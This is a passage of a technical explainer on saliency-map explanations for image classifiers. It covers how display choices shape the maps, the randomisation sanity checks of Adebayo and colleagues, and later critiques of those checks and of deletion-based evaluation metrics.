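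One can also drop the gradient's sign by taking absolute values, which Smilkov and colleagues found gave clearer pictures for ImageNet. They suggest that the sign there depends on the scene, because a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one. For handwritten digits, which are always white, a positive gradient indicates support for the class.

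The sign of an attribution can carry information in medical images. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades diabetic eye disease, they drew positive attributions in green and negative ones in red. The edges of lesions were positive and the interiors negative, so they inferred that the network focuses on the boundary. Absolute values would have removed this distinction and shown both parts as important.

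Next, software has to decide which value gets full brightness. Suppose five pixels have the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 10:

| Value | Scaled by the maximum | Clipped at 0.4, then scaled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

When the map is scaled by its maximum, it appears as a single bright dot on black. Clipping reveals four brightness levels among the other pixels, but it makes a value of 0.4 look the same as one 25 times as large.

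Gradient maps do contain such outliers. Smilkov and colleagues report that a few pixels have much higher gradients than average, and that a map may come out almost entirely black unless these values are capped. They found that capping values at the 99th percentile was enough, which gives about 500 pixels full brightness in a map of 224 by 224 pixels. The cap makes the map readable, but it hides differences among the pixels to which the score is most sensitive. XRAI, a method described in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, instead pools attributions within segments of the image to reduce the effect of outliers.

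Scaling each map separately also hides how large its original values were. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still located them correctly, which Selvaraju and colleagues regard as robustness. A viewer who saw only those maps would not guess that the network had given both animals a probability of nearly zero.

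The photograph can alter how the map looks. One display in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* multiplies the photograph's pixels by their attributions. In the three-pixel example, a white baseline gives the black pixel q the highest attribution, but q still appears black in such a display. Smilkov and colleagues also warn that when gradients are multiplied by the image, a sharp edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the picture even if the gradients have none. In a half-transparent overlay of a grey map on a grey photograph, a bright pixel of low importance (0.9 and 0.1) looks the same as a dark pixel of high importance (0.1 and 0.9).

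### How the drawing changes viewers' judgements

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested some of these choices on 90 people. Each participant completed 60 trials. In each trial they saw nine drawings of the same Grad-CAM map and selected those that captured the object in the photograph. A third of the participants saw heat maps with different lower and upper limits for the colour scale, another third saw contour lines, and the rest saw masks that showed only the area above a threshold.

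The type of drawing significantly affected the answers. For one map of a polar bear, a participant shown heat maps accepted six of the nine, while a participant shown masks accepted three. People were more willing to accept maps that spread beyond the object than maps that covered too little of it. They also more often accepted maps whose values were nearly all high or low.

These answers concern only whether a map matches an object, so they measure plausibility. They show that a designer can make an explanation more plausible without changing the attribution method or the network. A low cap on the colour scale enlarges the brightest area, so viewers would probably approve some maps because of it, although Zhao and colleagues did not isolate that effect.

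There is less evidence on colours. *The Effect of Visual and Interactive Representations* (2020) cites earlier research in which people read values more accurately from diverging scales, such as blue to white to red, than from scales that run in one direction. Diverging scales suit signed attributions, which have a midpoint at zero. The paper also notes that viewers can reliably tell apart only a limited number of colour or grey levels. *See What I Mean?* (2025), a user study of heat-map explanations, found that the choice of colour map significantly affected how visually impaired people used them.

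### The 2026 reporting checklist

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions:

- Items 1 to 3 cover the model and the exact output explained, the features and how the map was drawn, and the baseline.
- Items 4 to 7 cover what counts as a missing feature, the path and number of steps, the mathematical properties the method satisfies, and the approximation error and random seeds.
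- Items 8 to 10 ask for at least one randomisation test, one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

Only the second item concerns drawing. Under it, authors would state whether they took absolute values or normalised, clipped, smoothed, thresholded, aggregated or recoloured the attributions. Sarpong and Commey offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It doesn't include the layer that Grad-CAM uses, so authors would have to add that themselves.

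Their own example shows how easily a report can omit how the picture was drawn. For Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50 network, they give the baseline's blur width, the 200 steps and an integration error below 1%. Under the second item, they state only that the attribution is at pixel level. A reader could use this to recompute the numbers but not to redraw the picture, because the entry doesn't give the treatment of sign, the cap on values or the colour scale.

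## The randomisation tests of 2018

The randomisation test on Sarpong and Commey's checklist comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The Google Brain researchers compared the maps of a trained network with those of a copy that had random weights or had been trained on shuffled labels. Some methods produced much the same map for both networks, so a viewer could mistake a map of a useless network for an explanation.

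### The argument

Researchers usually have no correct map to compare with, and this argument doesn't need one:

1. Every task depends on certain things. Debugging a network, for example, depends on its weights.
2. If a map is useful for the task, it must change when those things change.
3. The maps from some methods hardly change.
4. Those methods are therefore unfit for that task.

Adebayo and colleagues use the term "invariance" for a change to the model or data that does not alter the map. Every method has invariances, and whether one is a fault depends on the task.

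The second premise holds only for changes to the weights that alter what the network computes. Renumbering the units in a layer, along with their weights, reorders the list of weights but leaves the computation the same, so a good map should not change. Randomising the weights avoids this problem because it destroys the network's accuracy. The third premise is a matter of degree, so the result depends on how one measures the similarity of two maps.

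### The weight test

The main experiment used Inception v3, an ImageNet network whose top five predictions include the correct class for 93.9% of test images. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers and recomputed the maps. They then did the same for each block of layers below in turn, until no trained weights remained after 17 steps. They call this cascading randomisation.

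The randomisation starts with the output layer, which turns the network's features into class scores. Randomising this layer alone makes the scores meaningless, but the layers below still detect what they learned to detect. A map that doesn't change after this step can't explain why the network chose one class over another. The later steps show which lower layers the map depends on.

In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. They also tested two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The results were the same whether they drew the random weights from a bell curve or a uniform distribution.

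### The label test

For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that an image of a 3 might be labelled 7. They trained a network until its answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. It could do this only by memorising the labels, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

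"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" gives the example of a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the maps stayed the same after the diagnoses were shuffled, they could not have explained anything about how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

This test is less conclusive than the weight test. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, one of the three reviewers pointed out that the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorise the image. A faithful method could then give similar maps for both networks. The reviewer still hoped to see a difference between the maps, and wanted more results on ImageNet because digit images have an unusual structure. The published label tests cover only images of digits and clothing.

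### Four measures of similarity

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by eye and with four measures. Two are rank correlations, one on the signed values and one on the absolute values. The third is the structural similarity index (SSIM). The fourth is the correlation between the two maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each block of 16 by 16 pixels.

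The two rank correlations can disagree completely. Suppose a map has five pixels, and randomising the network changes the sign of four of them:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained network | 5 | −4 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Randomised network | 5 | 4 | −3 | 2 | −1 |

The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1 and a grey-scale picture of them would not change, but the rank correlation of the signed values is exactly 0.

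To check the scale, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. The average score was within 0.005 of zero on all four measures. This confirms that unrelated images score about zero, but it doesn't show what a score of 0.4 means. Unlike noise, two maps of the same photograph may both contain its outline, so they can score well above zero even if neither depends on what the network learned.

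### The gradient map and Grad-CAM

The gradient map passed both tests. It changed as the weights became random and changed substantially when the network learned from shuffled labels. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially in the label test.

Passing is a matter of degree, however. Four of the researchers had reported a first version of the weight test in the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). It describes the rank correlation for gradients as falling at first and then staying remarkably steady while the middle blocks were randomised. The four concluded at the time that random and trained networks give similar explanations, and made no exception for the gradient map.

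Grad-CAM also passed. Its maps changed with the weights, and with shuffled labels they broke up into more separate patches. But the four measures gave conflicting results. Adebayo and colleagues note that in the published plots for Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM stays among the highest, along with that of the two methods that failed. One possible reason is that software enlarges a Grad-CAM map from a coarse grid, so most small areas are smooth whatever the weights are. The conclusion that Grad-CAM passed therefore depends on the other measures and on visual inspection.

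Later evidence supports the verdict on Grad-CAM more than the one on SmoothGrad. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied cascading randomisation to a network that detects crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. These are the rank correlations with the original maps:

| Random layers | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
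| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and that low-level image structure determines much of its map. The first conclusion is right, because randomising the classifier, which produces the diagnosis, changed the map little. But the correlation with the original map dropped sharply once earlier blocks were randomised too, so the map did depend on what those blocks had learned.

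### Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation failed the weight randomisation test. An early version of the paper stated that the method's maps stayed the same however much of the network was randomised. Adebayo and colleagues later corrected this in the notes to their code. The maps do not depend on the weights of the higher layers, but randomising the lower layers distorts them. Even so, the map from a completely random network looks very similar to the input image.

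The correction narrows the claim, but the main objection still holds because the higher layers choose between classes. The correction also fits Nie and colleagues' theory that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input.

Adebayo and colleagues trained an Inception v4 network to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. They then drew guided backpropagation maps of one X-ray for the trained network and for a copy with completely random weights, and found the two maps virtually indistinguishable. A doctor could not have told from either map whether the network had learned anything about bones.

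Other researchers found the same weakness in different networks. Sixt and colleagues repeated the cascade on 200 images and found that randomising the last layer of VGG-16 did not change its guided backpropagation maps. Most of the other methods with a modified backward pass failed too. For some of them, randomising the last layer only swapped positive and negative values throughout the map, so Sixt and colleagues compared both the new map and its negative with the original and kept the higher SSIM. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reports the same insensitivity to the higher layers of VGG-16 for guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and several related methods.

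The evidence against Guided Grad-CAM is weaker. The method multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, so when the network's weights are randomised, its bright regions should move while the fine detail remains. In the paper's experiments it hardly changed. A NIPS reviewer noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM pictures in the submitted paper looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation pictures. They showed detail even in a corner where the Grad-CAM map was zero and the product should also have been zero. If the published experiments used the same program, their results for Guided Grad-CAM are actually results for guided backpropagation.

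### Why the bird stays visible

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In the main example, a photograph of a small bird called a junco, the bird's outline was still visible in both kinds of map after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG reflected this. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues note that on this measure the curves for both methods coincide with the curve for the plain gradient, so all three were equally sensitive.

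In the label test the signs also changed, but the digit remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network had learned nothing general.

This is because both methods multiply the gradient by the input. If one pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and another 0.02, the second pixel's gradient has to be 45 times as large for the two to look equally important.

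The effect is extreme for digits. If an image is 80% black (value 0) with white strokes (value 1), it can be multiplied separately by two unrelated sets of random gradients, each gradient as likely to be negative as positive. The black pixels share the lowest absolute value in both products, and only the order within the strokes differs. The absolute rank correlation is about 0.98, and the signed one is about 0. Any method that multiplies by the input is therefore almost guaranteed a high absolute correlation on digits, even if its gradients have changed completely.

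To test whether photographs behave the same way, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet images by pairs of random vectors and compared the products. The input dominated the products, even as the noise increased. They conclude that methods that multiply the input by the gradient could mostly return the input when the gradients look like noise. A NIPS reviewer attributed the problem to the special role of zero, which makes some sense for digits but not for photographs.

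A linear model shows the difference between the methods exactly. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels with weights w, the gradient is w for every image. With random weights the gradient map is pure noise, so it passes the weight test. Integrated Gradients gives

(x − x′) × w

where x is the image and x′ the baseline input. With random weights and a black baseline, this is a noisy copy of the photograph. The paper prints w/2 instead of w, which is a slip. The slope is w at every point on the path, so its average is w, and with half of it the attributions would add up to only half the change in the score. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion, because it changes only the scale of the map.

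Whether these methods pass therefore depends on the display. If the software keeps the signs and shows them in two colours, viewers can see the change, though they may still notice the bird first. Taking absolute values removes the signs, which are the most sensitive part of the map. Scaling also hides the total of the attributions, which changes with the weights. Sundararajan and Taly printed that total under each map in *A Note about* (2018), their reply to the workshop version. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that their scaling hides the total, but argue that this would not change how people perceive the pictures.

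### Edges from a single random filter

A plain gradient can also show edges, so multiplying by the input can't explain every outline. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this with a very small network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results.

Each pixel feeds into nine units. Raising its value slightly changes the score through each unit that is switched on, at a rate equal to the filter weight that connects them. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is therefore

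Σ w(k, l) × a(i + k, j + l)

where k and l each run from −1 to 1, w(k, l) is a filter weight, and a is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. The pixel values affect the gradient only by deciding which units are on. Nine units have 512 possible patterns, so the map can contain at most 512 different values.

In an evenly lit area all nine units receive the same sum, so they are all on or all off, and the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, some units may be on and others off. A single row of pixels is enough to show this. Let each unit compute twice the brightness of its left neighbour minus that of its right neighbour, and let the row continue at the same brightness at both ends:

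| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit's sum | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Far from the edge, the gradient is 1 on both the dark and bright sides. Near the edge it takes other values because two units there are off. This filter is untrained, and many other filters would also mark the edge.

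Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may apply to networks with many convolutional layers, but don't prove it. One NIPS reviewer found the analysis hand-wavy and noted that the maps for this small network don't strictly imitate an edge detector. Another objected that a network with one convolutional layer is a combination of edge detection and pooling, so a map of edges may be the right explanation of it.

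That objection is correct, since the gradient in the table describes exactly how the score responds to each pixel. The derivation shows that visible outlines are not evidence of training, because the architecture can produce them from random weights, but it doesn't show that gradients are unfaithful.

### The edge detector and confirmation bias

Adebayo and colleagues compared the output of an edge detector, which uses neither training nor a network, with saliency maps of Inception v3 for three photographs, of a junco, corn and a terrier. They found the edge detector's output strikingly similar to some of the maps. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar by SSIM, and these methods were also the least sensitive to the randomisation tests.

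The edge detector outlines the bird, and a viewer who knows that the network's answer was "junco" can easily take the outline as the reason for that answer. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this is confirmation bias. The viewer sees the expected object and treats it as support for the explanation, although the edge detector would produce the same picture for any network and any answer.

In another comparison, the researchers removed everything except the edges from a photograph and drew the maps again. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same as before. The researchers take this to illustrate that saliency methods mostly use the edges of an image, but two closely related methods are not enough to support such a broad conclusion.

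A map's resemblance to the output of an edge detector is weak evidence that the map is unfaithful. Image networks do process edges, as a reviewer pointed out, so a faithful map may well contain them. The randomisation test can distinguish such a map from one that doesn't depend on the trained weights. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method whose maps can look like the output of an edge detector, and tests it on 100 ImageNet images with a completely random network. The correlation between the maps from the trained and random networks averaged 0.28. When each map kept only its values above 0.5, the overlap between the two was about 4% of their combined area. The maps therefore depended heavily on the trained weights, despite their appearance.

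### The limits of the claims

Adebayo and colleagues did not claim that passing the tests makes a method good. Grad-CAM passed, for example, but that rules out only one kind of failure. A program that used the weights only to choose a random pattern of dots would pass both the weight test and the label test but explain nothing. A NIPS reviewer wrote that the tests can identify bad explanations but not really good ones, and Sarpong and Commey call them necessary but not sufficient.

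*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* does not claim that a method that fails its tests is useless for everything. The method's maps may still give information about the network's architecture, and the paper accepts its use for tasks where that is enough. It describes the work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". A reviewer had asked for a recommendation on which methods to use, but the published paper only lists which ones passed and failed.

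Some later summaries are blunter. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) writes that only two of the methods fully passed and that the others gave visually very similar results whether or not the network had been properly trained. She adds that a failure is specific to a particular combination of method, network and task. Here she draws on Yona and Greenfeld (2021), who argue that the choice of tasks confounds the tests.

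The paper contains no experiment with users. Its warnings about confirmation bias and about analysts who mistake one map for another are based on the researchers' own inspection of the pictures. They acknowledge that their four measures capture similarity only broadly and that quantifying human visual perception is still an open research question. One reviewer asked what conclusions people should draw from the maps, and whether the tests help find methods that people interpret correctly.

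Adebayo and colleagues claimed that the approach applies to any kind of explanation, and it has since proved useful beyond heat maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied it to sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into features that people can label. In many settings, features from a model with random weights scored similarly on interpretability to those from a trained model. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely include a random model as a baseline.

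## The dispute over the randomisation tests

Critics of the randomisation tests accept that a map meant to explain a network has to depend on that network. They disagree with Adebayo and colleagues about what it means when two maps look alike or different. Their objections concern the sign of the attributions, the choice of task, noise in the maps, and how much of the network survives the randomisation.

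### Signed and unsigned attributions

The first objection appeared in June 2018, before the main paper. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly, who had helped develop Integrated Gradients, responded to the workshop version of the weight test. They repeated the cascade on a small network for handwritten digits and averaged the results over 50 images. The rank correlation between the old and new attributions stayed close to 1 when they used absolute values but fell to zero when they used signed values.

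They trace the high figure to the black pixels in digit images, which always get a value of zero with a black baseline. Two unrelated lists of positive random numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries are set to zero.

Sundararajan and Taly therefore left out the black pixels and compared absolute values on the strokes alone. The correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was randomised, then levelled off at about 0.4. It didn't reach zero because each attribution still has its pixel's brightness as a factor. Multiplying the same digit by two random vectors gives an average correlation of 0.424 on this measure, so the maps of the trained and randomised networks were about as similar as two random maps multiplied by the same image.

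Adebayo and colleagues included signed correlations in the main paper, so the two groups now agree on the numbers. They still disagree about what viewers notice, which may be mainly the unchanged outline. Sundararajan and Taly say a viewer could notice in a signed display that the trained network's maps highlight entire strokes, while the random networks' maps look disjointed. But they concede that researchers need to study how viewers interpret such differences. They also do not claim that Integrated Gradients is trustworthy, only that the test had not shown it to be untrustworthy.

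Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from multiplying by the input. They computed Integrated Gradients for an Inception network with and without the factor x − x′, the difference between the image and the baseline. Omitting this factor nearly halved the SSIM between the original maps and those of the randomised network. From the third randomised layer on, the maps without the factor looked random, while the maps with it kept the structure of the photograph.

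This confirms that the multiplication preserves the outline. Researchers should not necessarily drop it, because the result would then be an averaged sensitivity and would no longer add up to the change in the score. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing both versions and comparing them.

### Tasks with one object in the middle

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps from a random and a trained network are not evidence against a method when the image contains only the object being classified. For an image of a digit, a random network that responds to every stroke and a trained network that recognises the digit should both produce a map of the digit. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the same problem affects ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centred object.

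They express the argument as a causal graph, a diagram in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The model and the image both affect the map. The task affects the model, which learns from the task's labelled images, and it also determines which images the researchers use for the test. The task is therefore a common cause, or confounder, and a fair test has to take it into account. For an image x, the effect of training on the map is

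Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

Here S is the map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that image x comes from task t. If the sum has one ordinary task, this reduces to the original weight test.

Yona and Greenfeld add an artificial task. They delete the bottom half of each digit image with probability 1/2 and train a network to tell whole digits from half digits. If this task and ordinary digit recognition are equally likely beforehand, a whole digit has a 2/3 probability of coming from the ordinary task and a 1/3 probability of coming from the artificial one. For guided backpropagation, the difference between the maps is close to zero on the ordinary task but large on the half-digit task, so the total effect is not zero.

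In two further experiments, they designed the images so that they knew which part mattered:

- **Digits with shapes.** Each image contained a digit and possibly a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, both with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had to classify.
- **Paired photographs.** Each image combined a photograph from one group of five classes, such as espresso or banana, with one from another group, such as baboon or payphone. The label always came from the first group. After fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 network was right about 77% of the time. In the published example, its maps marked only the espresso, while those of a random network and of the network before fine-tuning marked both photographs.

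Guided backpropagation and the gradient map did equally well in these experiments. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

The results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of what a network has learned, but not the narrower objection that its maps hardly change with the class. Nie and colleagues' theory already predicts that training determines which parts of the image survive in the map. A network trained to ignore baboons can filter them out in its lower layers, which would remove them from the map for every class. Pairing an espresso with a banana and drawing a map for each would test the objection directly, as would randomising only the output layer of the fine-tuned network.

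The formula is also easy to satisfy, since a difference on one task is usually enough to make the sum non-zero. Yona and Greenfeld accept that the requirement may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods. They suggest comparing methods task by task, using artificial tasks whose correct maps are known.

Results may also vary with the type of data. Kokhlikyan and colleagues applied the weight test to BERT, a language model, after fine-tuning it to classify sentences as positive or negative. BERT represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. They added up the attributions along that list to get one value per word, and positive and negative values tend to cancel in this sum. Even with the input factor included, the attributions before and after randomisation had a median cosine similarity close to zero.

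They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images. But their main comparison uses different measures, SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. When they used rank correlation for both, the correlation fell to about zero in each case.

### Why random noise gets a good score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test measures similarity. For two maps A and B, SSIM multiplies two factors in each patch:

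(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

The first factor compares the average values, μ. The second compares the patterns, using each map's variance, σ², and the covariance of the two maps, σ_AB, which is positive if they tend to be high at the same pixels and zero if they are unrelated. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero.

Suppose both maps have the same average and a variance of 0.05, and C₂ is 0.0009, the usual value for maps scaled from 0 to 1. If the maps are identical, the covariance is also 0.05 and SSIM is 1. SSIM falls to 0.80 if the covariance is 0.04, and to 0.009 if the covariance is zero.

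Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed averages and non-negative covariances, the expected magnitude of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. A program that ignores the image and the network and draws new random noise each time produces maps with zero covariance, so it would get a nearly perfect score on a test that counts low similarity as success. They also prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps.

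Adebayo and colleagues found that random noise scores about zero and took this as a check on their scale. But this result is a problem when the score is used to rank methods, because gradients in deep ReLU networks change so abruptly from one input to the next that they statistically resemble noise. A low SSIM for the gradient map could therefore come from the randomised weights, from this noise or from both.

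The results for the mean squared difference show a sign of this. Binder and colleagues scaled each map to an average squared value of 1, so the expected squared difference between two unrelated maps with averages of zero is 1 + 1 = 2. The gradient map and Integrated Gradients came close to 2, the value that pure noise would give.

The theorem shows that noise is enough for a good score, but it does not show that a gradient map is only noise. Unlike a random generator, the gradient method gives the same map every time for the same network and image. A useful control would compare the gradient maps of two networks trained to the same accuracy from different random starts. If the maps differed as much as those of a trained and a random network, the weight test would give no information about the effect of training.

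Scaling the maps can also add noise. Adebayo and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute value, which depends on a single pixel and can vary greatly between maps. Binder and colleagues instead divide by the square root of the average squared value, which depends on every pixel. They note that a scale chosen for viewing maps may not be suitable for comparing them numerically.

### What survives when the top layers are random

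The cascade randomises layers starting from the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should therefore stay partly the same.

First, random upper layers cannot recover information that the lower layers have discarded. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer five times and used LRP to draw maps of three photographs. A fish, a golf ball and a flagstick remained visible in the maps, while the lake and the grass remained faint.

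Second, many networks have skip connections, which copy a layer's values past the next layers and add them back later. Randomising the weights on the main path leaves the copy intact. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34 and plotted the 1,000 class scores before and after, which were still clearly correlated. The LRP map also hardly changed, which was correct because the network was still computing much the same thing.

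Third, large activations tend to dominate the next layer even if its weights are random. Suppose ten units with an activation of 10 and 90 units with an activation of 1 all feed into one unit, through weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. The variances of the two groups' total contributions are proportional to 10 × 10² = 1,000 for the strong units and 90 × 1² = 90 for the weak ones. When the strong units' contribution is positive, the weak units' contribution exceeds it in only about 9% of draws. Parts of the image that strongly activate the last trained layer therefore usually remain prominent in the map.

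Binder and colleagues prove their result about large activations only for a single unit, and they support the extension to whole networks with examples. To connect activations to maps, they assume that inputs contributing more to a unit also get more credit. This assumption holds for gradient times input, Shapley values and a common version of LRP, but they don't claim it for the plain gradient.

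These arguments explain why a map might keep some of its structure, but not how much, and they don't explain complete similarity. Randomising the output layer of VGG-16 makes every class score a new random mixture of features, so at least the signs and relative sizes of the attributions should change. In the tests by Sixt and colleagues, however, the guided backpropagation maps did not change at all. Once every layer is random, no trained features remain to explain why two bone X-ray maps look the same.

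As a partial remedy, Binder and colleagues suggest randomising from the bottom layer up, which removes the strongly activated features first. Researchers could also restrict the comparison to parts of the image that the lower layers respond to, or leave out what passes through the skip connections. These refinements have to be adapted to each network design, so the test would lose its generality.

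### Deletion tests give a different ranking

Binder and colleagues began their study because deletion tests contradicted the randomisation results. A deletion test keeps the trained network fixed, removes the pixels or regions of the image that a map ranks highest, and measures how fast the class probability falls. If the network depends on what was removed, the probability should fall steeply.

One common score is the average fall in class probability over the steps. Suppose a photograph has a class probability of 0.9, and removing three regions in the order given by one map lowers it to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The usual formula adds the falls from the starting value (0.3, 0.5 and 0.6) and divides by the number of steps plus one, which gives 0.35. If another map's order gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, its score is 0.225. The first map scores higher because its order lowers the probability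 more in the first two steps, although both orders end at 0.3.

Binder and colleagues tested attribution methods on three networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In each photograph, they replaced the 30 regions of highest average attribution with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient map, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But in the randomisation test on the same networks, guided backpropagation did worse than these three methods.

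The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. If a photograph shows one dog, blurring the dog's details lowers the probability of the right class. A map that marks those details for every class can therefore score well on a deletion test of this kind because it locates the object, even if it can't explain why the network predicted one breed rather than another.

### Objections to deletion tests

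Deletion tests also have weaknesses. The network was not trained on photographs with missing pixels, so its predicted probability may fall because the image looks strange rather than because the evidence is gone. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the results depend on how pixels are removed. But they point out that deletion tests, unlike the weight test, are at least run on the trained network that people will use.

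Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested the deletion scores themselves. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, where it classified 86% of test images correctly, and compared four attribution methods with an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. They removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked. They replaced each pixel with either the average colour of the data set or a random colour:

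| Pixels removed first | Replacement | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest-ranked | Average colour | Gradient times input |
| Highest-ranked | Random colour | SHAP |
| Lowest-ranked | Either | Edge detector |

If a map is good, removing its lowest-ranked pixels first should change the output slowly. Yet the edge detector, which doesn't use the network, scored best on this version of the test, and gradient times input scored worst. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives low values to large areas of uniform colour, and that replacing these areas removes little information. Replacing every pixel along an edge with one average colour still leaves the edge's shape visible.

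The scores also conflicted on individual images. A good map should score high when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and low when the lowest-ranked are removed first. For SHAP, however, the two scores had a positive correlation of 0.77 across images. This is probably because the class probability of some images drops easily whichever pixels are removed, so the score partly measures how fragile the network's prediction is.

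The ranking of the methods also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured its consistency on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, while researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The method with the best average score may therefore give a worse map than another method for a particular image. The study covers one small network and one data set, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration that such scores can be unreliable, not as proof that they always are.

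In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a way round the problem of strange images. Their test, ROAR, removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training image and trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network has been trained on images with missing pixels, a large loss of accuracy suggests that those pixels were informative. Tomsett and colleagues note that ROAR needs a lot of computing and can only assess a method as a whole, not a single map. The new network may also learn to use clues that the original one ignored. If a timestamp and a tumour both reveal the diagnosis, removing the timestamp may not reduce the new network's accuracy, even if the original network relied on it entirely. ROAD, a 2022 alternative, avoids retraining by filling each gap with a noisy average of the neighbouring pixels.

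### Two repairs to the weight test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two new versions of the weight test in response to these criticisms. The smooth version adds random noise to the image 50 times and averages the resulting maps for each network, which reduces the noise in the maps before their similarity is computed. It also randomises the layers from the bottom up.

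On ImageNet, smoothing raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods considerably and hardly affected guided backpropagation or LRP with the z⁺-rule. This supports the view that noise had made the gradient methods look better than they were. But the largest gap between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that smoothing removes accounts for a small part of the gap. Smoothing also changes what is being tested, since averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image is SmoothGrad. A score for the smoothed gradient map doesn't apply directly to the plain gradient map that a user might see.

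The efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is low if most pixels fall into one bin and high if they are spread evenly. The score is the relative rise in entropy after the whole network has been randomised:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

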